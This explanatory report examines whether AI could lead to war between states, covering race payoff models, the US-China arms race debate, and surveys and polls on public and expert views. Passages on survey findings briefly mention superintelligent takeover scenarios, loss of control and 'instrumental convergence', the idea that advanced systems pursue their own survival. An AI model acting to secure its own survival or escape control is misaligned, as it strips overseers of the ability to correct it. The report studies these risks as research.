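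One argument is that AI could lead to war by changing how governments weigh the risks and benefits of fighting. It could make a first strike more rewarding or a rival's strength harder to judge. A ban on one kind of weapon might leave both pressures in place.

Structural pressure also affects how carefully states and companies build AI. For example, two states might each choose whether to test their military AI thoroughly or rush it into service. If only one rushes, it gains an advantage worth 2 and its rival loses 2. Each rushed system also carries a risk of accidents that, on average, leaves both states worse off by 1.5.

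| | The other state tests | The other state rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **It tests** | 0 | −3.5 |
| **It rushes** | 0.5 | −3 |

The numbers are the payoffs to the state on the left. That state is better off by 0.5 if it rushes, whatever the other state does. The other state faces the same choice, so both rush and end up at −3, although both could have had 0. More honest leaders or more skilful engineers wouldn't help much as long as the payoffs stay the same.

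Rendall and colleagues argue that a country racing to build superintelligence faces a "triple risk" because it could lose the race, provoke a war, or build something nobody can control. They think the third risk makes an AI race worse than past arms races, because even the winner may lose everything. They quote a warning by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was falling behind a rival.

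Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion in 2024. He argued that if the United States builds a large lead, it can use part of that lead to work on safety and then set the rules for everyone else. Rendall and his co-authors reply that this works only if China doesn't start a preventive war in the meantime, and if the American government of the day wants to use its lead for safety. The first condition is a serious difficulty for Aschenbrenner, because a larger lead is also a larger shift in power. However, warning a country that racing is dangerous doesn't solve its problem, because it ends up with −3.5 in the table if it stops to be careful while its rival rushes.

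A weakness of the structural account is that it identifies the direction of the pressure on states but not its strength. States had structural reasons to escalate their conflicts over the internet, and mostly they didn't. States can also change the structure. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a Soviet accident would have endangered the United States too. In the table, anything that reduces the harm from an accident from 1.5 to 0.5 improves the result of a race from −3 to −1, even if both states keep rushing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, used mathematical models of the race to AGI and found that risks which threaten all the players could create conditions for cooperation.

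### Is there an arms race at all?

Some critics think the AI race between the United States and China is mostly talk. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that there was no AI arms race in the usual sense. Scholars normally use the term when rival states increase their military spending unusually fast in response to each other, and spending on military AI was too small for that. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Pentagon's budget request for AI more than doubled from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. AI still made up only about 0.2% of the Pentagon's 2024 request, which totaled around $842 billion.

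These budgets leave out most AI development, because private companies pay for it, and the results can still end up in military hands. Scharre still saw reason to worry. He had already written in Foreign Affairs (2019) that the real danger was the *perception* of a race, which would lead every country to use AI systems before they were safe.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A Transformer article that draws on a paper he co-wrote gives examples. At a 2018 Senate hearing about Facebook's misuse of personal data, Mark Zuckerberg warned that regulation could make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".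 Two months later he co-wrote the MAIM proposal, which warns against bids for dominance.

AI companies have reasons to warn about China, since fear of it brings them government contracts and lighter regulation. The political scientist Jack Snyder argued in *Myths of Empire* (1991) that something similar happened in earlier great powers, where groups that stood to gain from expansion, such as navies and heavy industry, joined forces and won public support by exaggerating foreign threats. If the pressure to compete comes partly from such groups, an arms race isn't inevitable, because it depends on domestic politics as well as on the lack of an authority above states.

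The evidence that China isn't racing is weaker than the number of people citing it suggests. Transformer's article and the passage on the race in Rendall and colleagues both rely heavily on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work, so they aren't independent confirmation. All of these sources depend mainly on what China says and does in public, and a government that was racing in secret would look much the same. China did announce in 2017 that it wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. The historian Niall Ferguson believes that a dangerous arms race is already under way and stresses that China's president is a Marxist-Leninist with ambitions to outdo Mao. On the American side, the Kroc Institute, a peace research centre at the University of Notre Dame, reports that Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, has announced a plan to make the armed forces "AI-first". However, Washington has repeatedly loosened its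 controls on selling advanced chips to China, which would be odd if it were racing.

Some experts argue that talk of an AI arms race can bring one about. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) warns that us-versus-them language helps to win support from the US government but also gives China a reason to join the race. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares the American reaction to DeepSeek in January 2025, when Senator Chuck Schumer called DeepSeek a wake-up call, with the panic over the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957. After Sputnik, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By 1961 American intelligence had found that the United States was well ahead, but the country still built a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union eventually built even more of its own.

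Under the bargaining theory, AI could lead to war even without a race, though critics of the claim that countries are racing to build AI sometimes write as if it couldn't. A preventive war requires only that one state is about to pull far ahead and another sees it coming. If China isn't trying to build superintelligence and an American company succeeds, China becomes the declining state in the worked example, with less time to catch up than if it had been racing all along.

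## Where do the public and the experts agree and differ?

Whether the public or experts worry more about AI varies between surveys. In 2023 American voters rated the dangers of AI higher than AI researchers did, but in 2026 AI experts thought a deadly event caused by AI was much more likely than the public did. When the question is about world war and doesn't mention AI, the two groups give almost the same answer. Only one study seems to have directly compared their views on AI and war between states, and its experts specialized in AI, not war.

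### A question about war between the United States and China

That comparison comes from an October 2023 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, described in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024). They analysed answers from 396 registered US voters and 118 AI researchers. Both groups rated the likelihood and impact of 18 risks, from misinformation and biased systems to the collapse of civilisation. One item was about how likely an AI arms race between the United States and China is to lead to direct military conflict.

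This item is closer to the fear of war between states than the polls described earlier, because it specifies the states, the cause and the outcome. But it covers only the end of the argument from global reach, since it starts from an arms race. People could also read it in two ways. A voter who thinks an arms race has a 60% chance of happening, and a 20% chance of ending in war if it does, could answer 20% or multiply the two and answer 12%.

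Taking all 18 risks together, the voters thought them both likelier and graver than the researchers did. The paper's text gives no separate figure for war between the United States and China, so the overall gap is only indirect evidence about that item. Voters could be far more worried about misinformation and jobs and still agree with the researchers about war. The samples are also small. Even if both were random, a difference between the share of voters and the share of researchers who gave some answer would have to exceed about ten points to be clearly more than chance:

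$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{396}+\frac{0.25}{118}}\approx 0.10.$$

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also examined which risks grouped together in people's answers. In voters' answers about likelihood, geopolitical risks grouped with catastrophic ones. In researchers' answers about impact, conflict between great powers grouped with the catastrophic risks. This suggests that researchers thought such a conflict would be about as bad as the catastrophic risks, but it doesn't show that they thought one would lead to the other.

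The voters' pattern would make sense if they see war as a step towards catastrophe. A voter who gives war a 20% chance, and thinks one such war in ten would bring down civilisation, must put the chance of collapse at 2% or more. Doubling the chance of war would raise that minimum to 4%. But anxious people may rate every danger as likely, which would produce the same pattern whatever they believe about where a war would lead. Researchers could test this by checking whether voters' ratings of war predict their ratings of catastrophe better than their ratings of, say, misinformation do.

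These answers are now three years old. When respondents gave them, ChatGPT had been public for less than a year, and no AI agent had yet broken into a government website.

### Newer comparisons

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the public thinks a disaster caused by AI is less likely than experts do. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests) how likely it was that an event caused by AI would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, while the public gave 35%.

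The two surveys don't show that the public has become less worried since 2023 and the experts more worried, because they asked for different things. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had people rate a long list of risks, while the institute asked for the probability of one defined event. In a Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans said they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. Anyone who thought that outcome likely would have to think an event with 50 deaths at least as likely. The public's estimate of 35% therefore suggests that many people who call themselves concerned don't expect the outcome they are concerned about.

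The event in this forecast could be a war, but it could also be an accident, such as a railway signalling failure that kills 50 people. The experts and superforecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and after those from autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. Their 62% and 70% are therefore not estimates of the chance of war.

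Every year, Ipsos asks experts and the general public about the same list of risks for AXA, a French insurance group. AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2025) found that 84% of experts and 79% of the public saw a significant risk that geopolitical tensions would lead to a global war. The survey covered 3,595 experts and 23,000 members of the public, so the gap is too large to be chance, but it could partly come from where the respondents live. Europeans made up 48% of the experts and 43% of the public, and European experts were more worried about geopolitics than experts from any other region.

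The groups differed more when they had to choose their five most important risks from a list of 25. The experts ranked geopolitical instability second and the public ranked it sixth. The public's second choice was new security threats and terrorism, which did not make the experts' top ten. Among the public, men ranked geopolitical instability second and women ranked it ninth.

AI has since climbed in both rankings. In AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2026), AI and big data rose from fourth to first among experts and from seventh to second among the public. L'ADN's *Quels risques menaceront nos sociétés dans les 5 à 10 prochaines années* (2026) advises caution about these jumps because both the panel of respondents and the list of risks had changed.

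The two groups agree closely on why AI worries them, and war isn't among the main reasons. According to Infobae's *Por primera vez, los expertos en riesgos temen más a la IA* (2026), 34% of those who chose AI in each group gave human rights, bias and the misuse of data as their reason, and jobs came next. In the 2025 edition, only 4% of the experts and 5% of the public chose the gap in AI investment between regions, a reason that at least concerns relations between countries. But among those who picked cybersecurity, 39% of experts and 30% of the public gave cyberwarfare and the shutdown of essential services as their main concern. Some people who fear what states will do with AI probably put that fear under cybersecurity or geopolitics.

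The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Comparing general public views with expert opinions* cannot show whether the two groups agree about AI and war, because it includes only the experts' views on warfare. The center, at Elon University in North Carolina, asked American adults how AI would affect 15 parts of life and society by 2040. It asked experts similar questions and added ten more subjects, including warfare. Of the experts, 61% expected a negative effect on warfare and 14% a positive one. On the shared subjects, neither group was consistently more pessimistic. The experts were more pessimistic about inequality of wealth (70% to 37%) and politics (67% to 51%), and the public about jobs (55% to 43%). The experts were not a scientific sample, so these gaps are only a rough guide.

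| Source | Question | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Likelihood and impact of 18 AI risks, 2023 | Lower overall | Higher overall |
| AXA | Share who see a significant risk of global war, 2025 | 84% | 79% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Probability by 2050 of an AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, 2026 | 62% | 35% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | Share who expect AI to affect warfare badly by 2040 | 61% | Not asked |

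### What the experts are experts in

The word "expert" covers very different people in these surveys. In AXA's 2025 report, 82% of the experts worked for AXA, which counted every employee who answered as an expert, whatever their field. The share was 89% in 2026, according to L'ADN. These employees may well know more than most people about floods and insurance claims, but on the chance of a world war they are closer to well-informed members of the public, which could be why their answer is so similar to everyone else's.

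AI researchers know the technology, but that doesn't tell them how governments behave. A machine-learning specialist can judge how often a targeting system is likely to make mistakes, but has no special expertise in whether Beijing would respond to one with missiles. Scholars of war know more about governments but less about AI. The danger of a preventive war depends on how suddenly AI could shift power, and there is little historical evidence about that. When the researchers in 2023 rated AI's risks lower than voters did, they may have been right about AI and no better informed than the voters about war.

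Surveys of AI researchers often leave out war. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning, and 111 rated their agreement with nine statements drawn from interviews with AI experts. None of the statements concerns war between states. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That figure may be too high, because only 10% of those emailed responded and concerned researchers may have been more likely to do so. If they were twice as likely to respond, the true share among everyone Field emailed would be about 63%.

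Field found two clusters of belief. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and they tended to think catastrophic risks were overstated. Others expected AI to develop drives of its own and worried much more. Neither view settles whether AI could lead to war. If AI stays a perfectly obedient tool, the danger lies in what its owners, including militaries, order it to do.

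An older survey, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), did include war. In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett wrote to 135 researchers on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say which of several scenarios was responsible. The scenarios included a war made worse by developments in AI, a takeover by a superintelligent system, and deliberate misuse. The researchers disagreed widely about which scenario was most likely, and most were unsure of their own estimates.

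The assumption limits what we can learn about war from these answers. A researcher might put the chance of existential catastrophe at 10% and expect war to be responsible in 20% of those cases, which gives a 2% chance of existential catastrophe through war. The same researcher might think there is a 30% chance that AI will contribute to a major war, nearly always one that humanity survives, but a survey of this kind would record only the 2% estimate.

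Expert panels can disagree with each other more than experts disagree with the public. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk in a Delphi study, a method in which experts answer, see what the others said and may revise their answers. They judged that 18 of the 24 had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if things continued as they were. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains that a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm as large as the collapse of democratic norms. If each of the 18 had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent of one another, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be

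$$1-0.9^{18}\approx 0.85.$$

The risks surely aren't independent, so the true implication is less extreme. Still, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel points to a lower figure. Its median expert gave a 62% chance of a major AI event by 2050, and experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it came, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031 of an event that needs only 50 deaths to count. The Delphi experts' broader definition explains some of the difference, since it includes harm that kills nobody. It is still hard to identify a single "expert view", and a headline comparing it with the public's view depends heavily on which panel the writer picked.

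People who study war have mostly made arguments about AI and run few surveys. In a study presented at Harvard's Belfer Center, researchers asked specialists and superforecasters how likely a nuclear war with at least 10 million deaths is by 2045. A similar survey could easily include a question about how much AI adds to that risk. Broader surveys of leaders, like public polls, treat war and AI as separate subjects. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), 18% of respondents named confrontation over trade and finance as the top risk for 2026, and 14% named armed conflict between states.

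### Comparing the arguments

People can agree on a number for different reasons. The table compares what lay people have said about AI and war with the two kinds of expert argument.

| | Lay people | AI researchers who fear catastrophe | Scholars of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it off? | A faulty machine, a reckless leader or an enemy | An AI system that nobody can control, or people who misuse one | Governments that fail to make or keep a deal |
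| What should rules prevent? | Rivals who carry on while others stop | Companies building or releasing unsafe systems | Sudden shifts in power, surprise attacks and misjudgements |
| How large is the harm? | A war, perhaps a nuclear one | Mass death or human extinction | Anything from a brief clash to nuclear war |
| What is war's part? | It is the catastrophe | It is one of several routes to catastrophe | It is the outcome to explain |

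The argument from global reach is structural, like those made by scholars of war. But the stories people tell are closer to those of AI researchers. One British focus group participant feared that a machine would fail and start a nuclear war by giving a wrong missile warning. The forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey also put errors in critical systems near the top of their list of causes. Scholars of war differ from all these groups because they doubt that wars start by accident.

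Experts also leave steps out of their arguments. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-interview series whose guests include many AI researchers. The arguments typically had five premises, and 76% of the 1,943 conclusions rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. About a third of the causal claims were also unstated. So when people in a focus group jump from AI to war without explaining how, that alone doesn't show that they reason worse than experts.

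The comparison is a little unfair to both sides. A podcast guest has hours to set out an argument, while the survey respondents quoted earlier had only a text box. Koçak and colleagues inferred the speakers' missing premises by assuming they were coherent, which is generous. Constructing the argument from global reach out of the public's remarks about enemies and missing rules is generous in the same way.

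On existential risk, optimistic and pessimistic guests seldom disagreed about present facts. They differed mainly over what would happen and what causes what. Koçak and colleagues did not include war among the three topics they compared in this way, but the same division fits the argument from global reach quite well. Scholars of war could accept much of its description of the present, which covers borders, states' aims and missing rules, but they object to the claim that colliding interests lead to fighting.

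Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, argued on a podcast that breakthroughs in AI spread through the industry so quickly that nobody can gain a lasting, decisive advantage. He therefore sees AI's spread as a reason for calm, whereas members of the public who argue from AI's global reach see it as the source of the trouble. Theories of preventive war partly support his view.

The three groups also want rules for different purposes, even when they use the same words. Some of the American conservatives described earlier wanted a binding agreement because they feared that otherwise only their own country would be restrained. The MIT AI Risk Initiative calls for enforceable rules on developers, and for coordination across borders where one country can't deal with a risk alone. A treaty that made every company test its models could satisfy both groups, but if it let one country pull far ahead,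 scholars of war would still worry that other countries would be tempted to attack it.

The main source of confusion in this table is how many deaths each question involves. In another part of its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute defined a global catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive, which today would be over 800 million. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population. Someone could therefore be certain that AI will cause a third world war as deadly as the second, relative to population, and still correctly answer that the chance of a catastrophe is close to zero. The median expert gives an AI-related catastrophe a 1% chance by 2030, even if AI progress is rapid. That estimate is compatible with a citizen's expectation of war, because a war could kill far fewer than 10% of people.

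In the same survey, it was unclear whether a war over AI would count as an AI catastrophe. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if AI progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Forecasters who attributed a high share to AI argued that it would be so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Others treated dangers such as nuclear war as separate. If a government launched nuclear weapons because it feared its rival's AI, the first group would count the deaths under AI, and some of the second would probably count them under nuclear war, even if both groups agreed on exactly what had happened.

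### Alarm, complacency or different questions

The public may be exaggerating the risk. Slovic found that lay people judge hazards largely by dread, and a war run by machines is a particularly dreadful prospect. But when the experts in his research judged bicycles or power stations, they could consult records of how many people those had killed. Experts who rate the risk of a war between great powers over AI lower than the public does may dread it less, but they have no such records to support their estimates.

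There is also some evidence that experts are complacent. Field found that the least concerned researchers were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Only 21% of all respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced systems will tend to pursue certain sub-goals, such as their own survival, whatever their final aims. Unfamiliarity with these ideas may make researchers less concerned, but it could equally be that worried researchers read about the subject while those who think it far-fetched don't. Researchers also earn their living from AI, which gives them a reason to think well of it, though the safety researchers in the sample earn theirs by working on its dangers. Field did not ask respondents about war, so none of this bears directly on it.

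The difference in survey questions explains the conflicting results better than public alarmism or expert complacency does. Experts appear calmer than the public when researchers average ratings of 18 risks, but more worried when asked for the probability of one defined event. In 2026 the experts' probability was nearly twice the public's, which is hard to explain if the public is generally alarmist or experts are generally complacent. Views have probably changed somewhat since 2023, because AI has become far more capable, but nobody has repeated the same questions with both groups to measure the change.

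Even a carefully defined forecasting question can miss what people care about. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance that this would happen by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered a halt to foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The order didn't count because the models had already been released, but that distinction would have mattered very little to users abroad who had just lost access.

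A fairer test of the gap over war would also ask scholars of international relations the question about the United States and China, and would state clearly whether they should assume the arms race is already happening. If the scholars rated war less likely than both voters and AI researchers did, those two groups, which now seem to disagree, would share a belief about how states behave that specialists in war reject. If the scholars rated war more likely, the fears of voters in 2023 would have more expert support than the AI researchers' ratings suggested.

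## Does the fear make people want restraint or a stronger military?

People who expect other states to use AI against them disagree about how to respond. In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that Eric Schmidt founded to promote American strength in technology, surveyed Americans. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 87% thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. Yet 48% opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons for conflicts with other countries, and 39% supported it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 35% of Americans expect an attack but oppose the weapons, and at least 26% expect one and support them.

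Knowing that someone fears a foreign government's AI doesn't help much in predicting which policy they want. It helps more to know how they feel about military force in general and what they think that government will do.

### Risk and support in nine countries

The best international evidence comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). For this study, Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries (China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States) in January 2026. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their predictions and methods before collecting data. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate").

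| | Non-lethal | Lethal |
|---|---|---|
| **AI supports a decision** | Find enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identify possible targets for air strikes |
| **A human stays involved** | Recommend safe evacuation routes during combat | Suggest ways to attack during combat |
| **AI acts by itself** | Control drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detect and destroy enemy units |

In every country people preferred the non-lethal uses, and the system that destroys enemy units by itself got the least support. Even so, its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain (3.89). The question described it as a *defence* system, though, and a weapon built for attacking would probably have got less support. Support was higher in China and Taiwan than in Europe, but differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation.

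Jungherr and colleagues predicted that people who saw more risk in AI would support its military use less, but they found the opposite. Among people who were alike on the study's other measures, support rose by about 0.10 points for each extra point on the seven-point risk scale. Someone who scored 6 on risk would be about 0.4 points more supportive than someone who scored 2. This effect is fairly small: the same difference in how much *benefit* people saw in AI went with 1.8 points more support, and the same difference in how hawkish they were went with about 0.7 points more.

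Jungherr and colleagues offer two explanations. One is the security dilemma. People may worry about AI because it is powerful, assume that other states are already building it into their armed forces, and conclude that their own country has to do the same. The other is that a high risk score partly reflects a belief that AI is important, and someone who believes this may expect great benefits as well as great dangers. The survey measured everyone only once, and the researchers say they can't use it to tell these explanations apart.

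Their other results that bear on the choice mostly count against the security dilemma. The risk questions asked about job losses, losing control over one's life, parties manipulating voters, and threats to humanity's existence. None was about other states, so someone with a high score may have been thinking of losing their job. People with more confidence in international rules were more supportive of military AI, although they should feel less need for it. The link between perceived risk and support was fairly similar across countries, although we would expect it to be stronger in Finland and Taiwan, which each have a threatening neighbour, than in Spain. Distrust of China wasn't associated with support for military AI anywhere, even in Taiwan. Distrust of Russia was weakly associated with it in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland.

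The idea that risk scores measure importance fits better, since both perceived risk and perceived benefit were associated with more support. But some people may give high ratings to nearly everything in a questionnaire. That would also explain why confidence in international rules was associated with support, and why people who opposed autonomous weapons on principle were very slightly more supportive of the non-lethal uses. This can't fully explain the results, because the hawkishness questions included one where agreeing lowered the score. Researchers could test it by reversing the wording of half the risk questions.

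A further problem is the phrase "alike in the other respects". People who see great risk in AI may also see little benefit in it, and the 0.10 figure leaves that out because it compares people who see equal benefit. Jungherr and colleagues also report the two effects on a common scale, as 0.13 for risk and 0.63 for benefit. If $r$ is the correlation between seeing risk and seeing benefit, and we ignore the other traits, the overall link between risk and support is

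$$0.13+0.63\,r,$$

which becomes negative once $r$ falls below about −0.21. That would be only a modest correlation. So worried people could still be less supportive of military AI on the whole, even though the study found the opposite among people who see equal benefit.

The Gallup survey gives some reason to think that people who expect AI to worsen national security risks are also less likely to support AI-enabled weapons. Adults under 40, women and Democrats were more likely than others to say that AI would make those risks worse, and younger adults, women and Democrats were also less likely to support the weapons. This compares groups, so it can't show that the same individuals hold both views. Still, it is safer to read the nine-country result as a sign that general worry about AI doesn't reliably make people oppose military AI than as proof that fear of AI makes them support it.

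People who said that machines should never make life-and-death decisions were clearly less supportive of the system that kills by itself, but about as supportive as everyone else of the six uses taken together. Someone can therefore want a ban on one kind of weapon and still support almost all other military uses of AI.

### When another country builds it first

Americans were more likely to support developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons when Gallup asked them to suppose that other countries had done so first. Support rose from 39% to 53%, and opposition fell from 48% to 32%. At least 14% of Americans therefore seem to support developing these weapons only if another country does so first.

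The Americans who changed their answer would rather nobody had the weapons, and want them only as a response. In the earlier example about testing or rushing military AI, by contrast, each state gained by rushing no matter what the other did. The difference seems encouraging, because two countries of such people could both be content without the weapons.

But they have to guess what the other country is doing. Suppose a voter thinks that building the weapons needlessly would do harm worth 1, and that being without them when the rival has them would do harm worth 3. If $q$ is the probability that the rival is building them, the voter prefers to build when

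$$3q>1-q,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q>0.25.$$

A one-in-four suspicion is enough for voters to support building weapons. If voters in the other country reason the same way, and each public learns that the other is suspicious, both countries may build weapons that most of their citizens didn't want. This security dilemma among voters could arise without hawks in either country.

The condition in Gallup's question is also close to being met. Jungherr and colleagues describe autonomous drones and ground robots as an important feature of Ukraine's defence against Russia, and cite reports that AI helped select targets for the American air strikes on Iran in 2026. Anyone who follows that news might reasonably think others have already started. Some of the 48% who were opposed may therefore not have thought about rivals until Gallup mentioned them.

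The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Gallup asked people to take the rival's weapons as given, which removes the doubt that makes the real decision hard, and its follow-up question may have hinted that they were expected to change their minds. Michael Horowitz avoided the second problem in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016) by giving randomly chosen groups of Americans different scenarios. Support for developing autonomous weapons still rose significantly when other countries or armed groups were developing them. Jungherr and colleagues also cite work by DiGiuseppe and colleagues (2025), which links perceived competition and adversaries' behaviour to greater support for autonomous and AI-enabled military capabilities. Both studies support the security dilemma explanation better than the nine-country survey does, because they are about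 rivals, while the survey's risk questions were about AI in general.

### Messages about an arms race

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested whether warnings of war make people want restraint. They surveyed 2,000 American adults in 2018, before most people had used a chatbot, and published the results in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019). AI did not yet seem very threatening. The questionnaire, published as GovAI's *Appendix B*, asked random subsets of respondents about different global risks. About 49% gave a conflict between major countries more than a 60% chance of happening within ten years, but only 28% said this about harmful consequences of AI. ("Conflict" included economic and cyber conflicts as well as war.)

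For the experiment, everyone read that leading analysts saw an AI arms race beginning between the United States and China. Zhang and Dafoe then divided them at random into four groups of about 500:

- One group read nothing more.
- Another read a short news article saying that the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China.
- A third read that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
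- The last read the same warning, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Everyone then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race, even if it had to give up some advantages.

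On average, people weakly agreed with both statements, one favoring cooperation and the other more military AI. Their answers to the two were almost uncorrelated, so someone who wanted cooperation was about as likely as anyone else to want more military AI. Many respondents evidently didn't see the two as alternatives, though politicians tend to present them that way.

Only the warning with Musk's quotation clearly changed opinions, by making people less keen on military investment. This suggests that fear of war can lead to restraint when somebody explains that the race itself is the danger. I wouldn't put much weight on it, though, because the other group that read about catastrophic war didn't respond in the same way. Three messages and two statements make six comparisons, and if none of the messages had any real effect, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% level would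 be about

$$1-0.95^6\approx 0.26,$$

treating the comparisons as independent.

More recent polls have mostly included the argument about China in the question, without a comparison group. America's New Majority Project, a polling project linked to the Republican politician Newt Gingrich, asked the same people whether they preferred policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, before and after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Afterwards, 33% did, which the project calls a 14% increase. That probably means a rise of 14 percentage points, from 19%, though it could mean a relative rise of 14%, from about 29%. Two-thirds still didn't choose the fastest development after a prompt designed to make it attractive.

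### Support for slowing down

Public First polled people in six Western countries for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026, days after several heads of AI companies had called for slower development. It surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain, according to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). In each country, between 45% and 51% said that AI was already advanced enough and that developers should pause to reduce the risks, while between 31% and 40% wanted them to continue for the sake of the benefits. A pause was the more popular option in every country, but the margin of error was 2.2 points, so even Britain's 51% may not be a majority.

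Politico also asked people whether it was acceptable for their country to fall behind others in AI if that meant developing it more responsibly and safely. In Canada and Britain, 53% said yes. To Pontiki's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026) reports that this was the most common answer in several countries, though not necessarily a majority. Digi24, a Romanian news site, describes the same result as a majority. Almost half of the Americans who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 said that the United States shouldn't let itself fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

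Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain are already behind the United States and China, so their citizens give up little by accepting that position, whereas Americans would give up a lead. British opinion had also looked more evenly divided two years earlier, when the Center for Data Innovation (2024) reported that 43% of adults gave priority to responsible development and 39% to staying at the frontier. The questions were different, so this is at most weak evidence that opinion has changed.

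American polls find a similar preference for caution. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research centre NORC conducted from 24 to 28 September. Of those surveyed, 64% thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. Republicans gave competition more weight than Democrats did.

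Those ratings show which goal is more popular, but respondents didn't have to choose between them. Eight in ten and nearly half add up to well over 100%, so roughly a quarter of Americans or more must have rated both as highly important. The poll doesn't show which goal these people would choose if control over AI meant falling behind China.

Other pollsters did make respondents choose. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), published by Fox News in December 2025, reported that eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The word "careful" makes the first option sound better. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research, which stated the tradeoff more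 directly. A majority wanted stricter rules even when the question said that the United States might lose its lead to China. In Gallup's survey, 79% of Americans called it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, but Americans still preferred to keep rules for safety and security even if development slowed.

People who want rules for AI don't necessarily want to stop its development. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. In the poll, 78% preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation, while 8% preferred no regulation. Voters also preferred standards to a ban on more powerful systems, by 66% to 21%. They chose a temporary ban by a wide margin only when the alternative was no rules.

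An earlier exercise found the same preference for moderate rules. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, which designs ways for the public to influence technology, asked 1,000 Americans what they wanted ensured so that AI would be safe for the public. Participants repeatedly chose between two statements and could add their own. The project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) ranks the 136 statements by how often participants chose each one. A call for sufficient regulation came second, with a score of 66, and "let it run wild" came last, with 20. The statement that AI models are dangerous and "should be regulated like nuclear weapons" came third from last, with 35.

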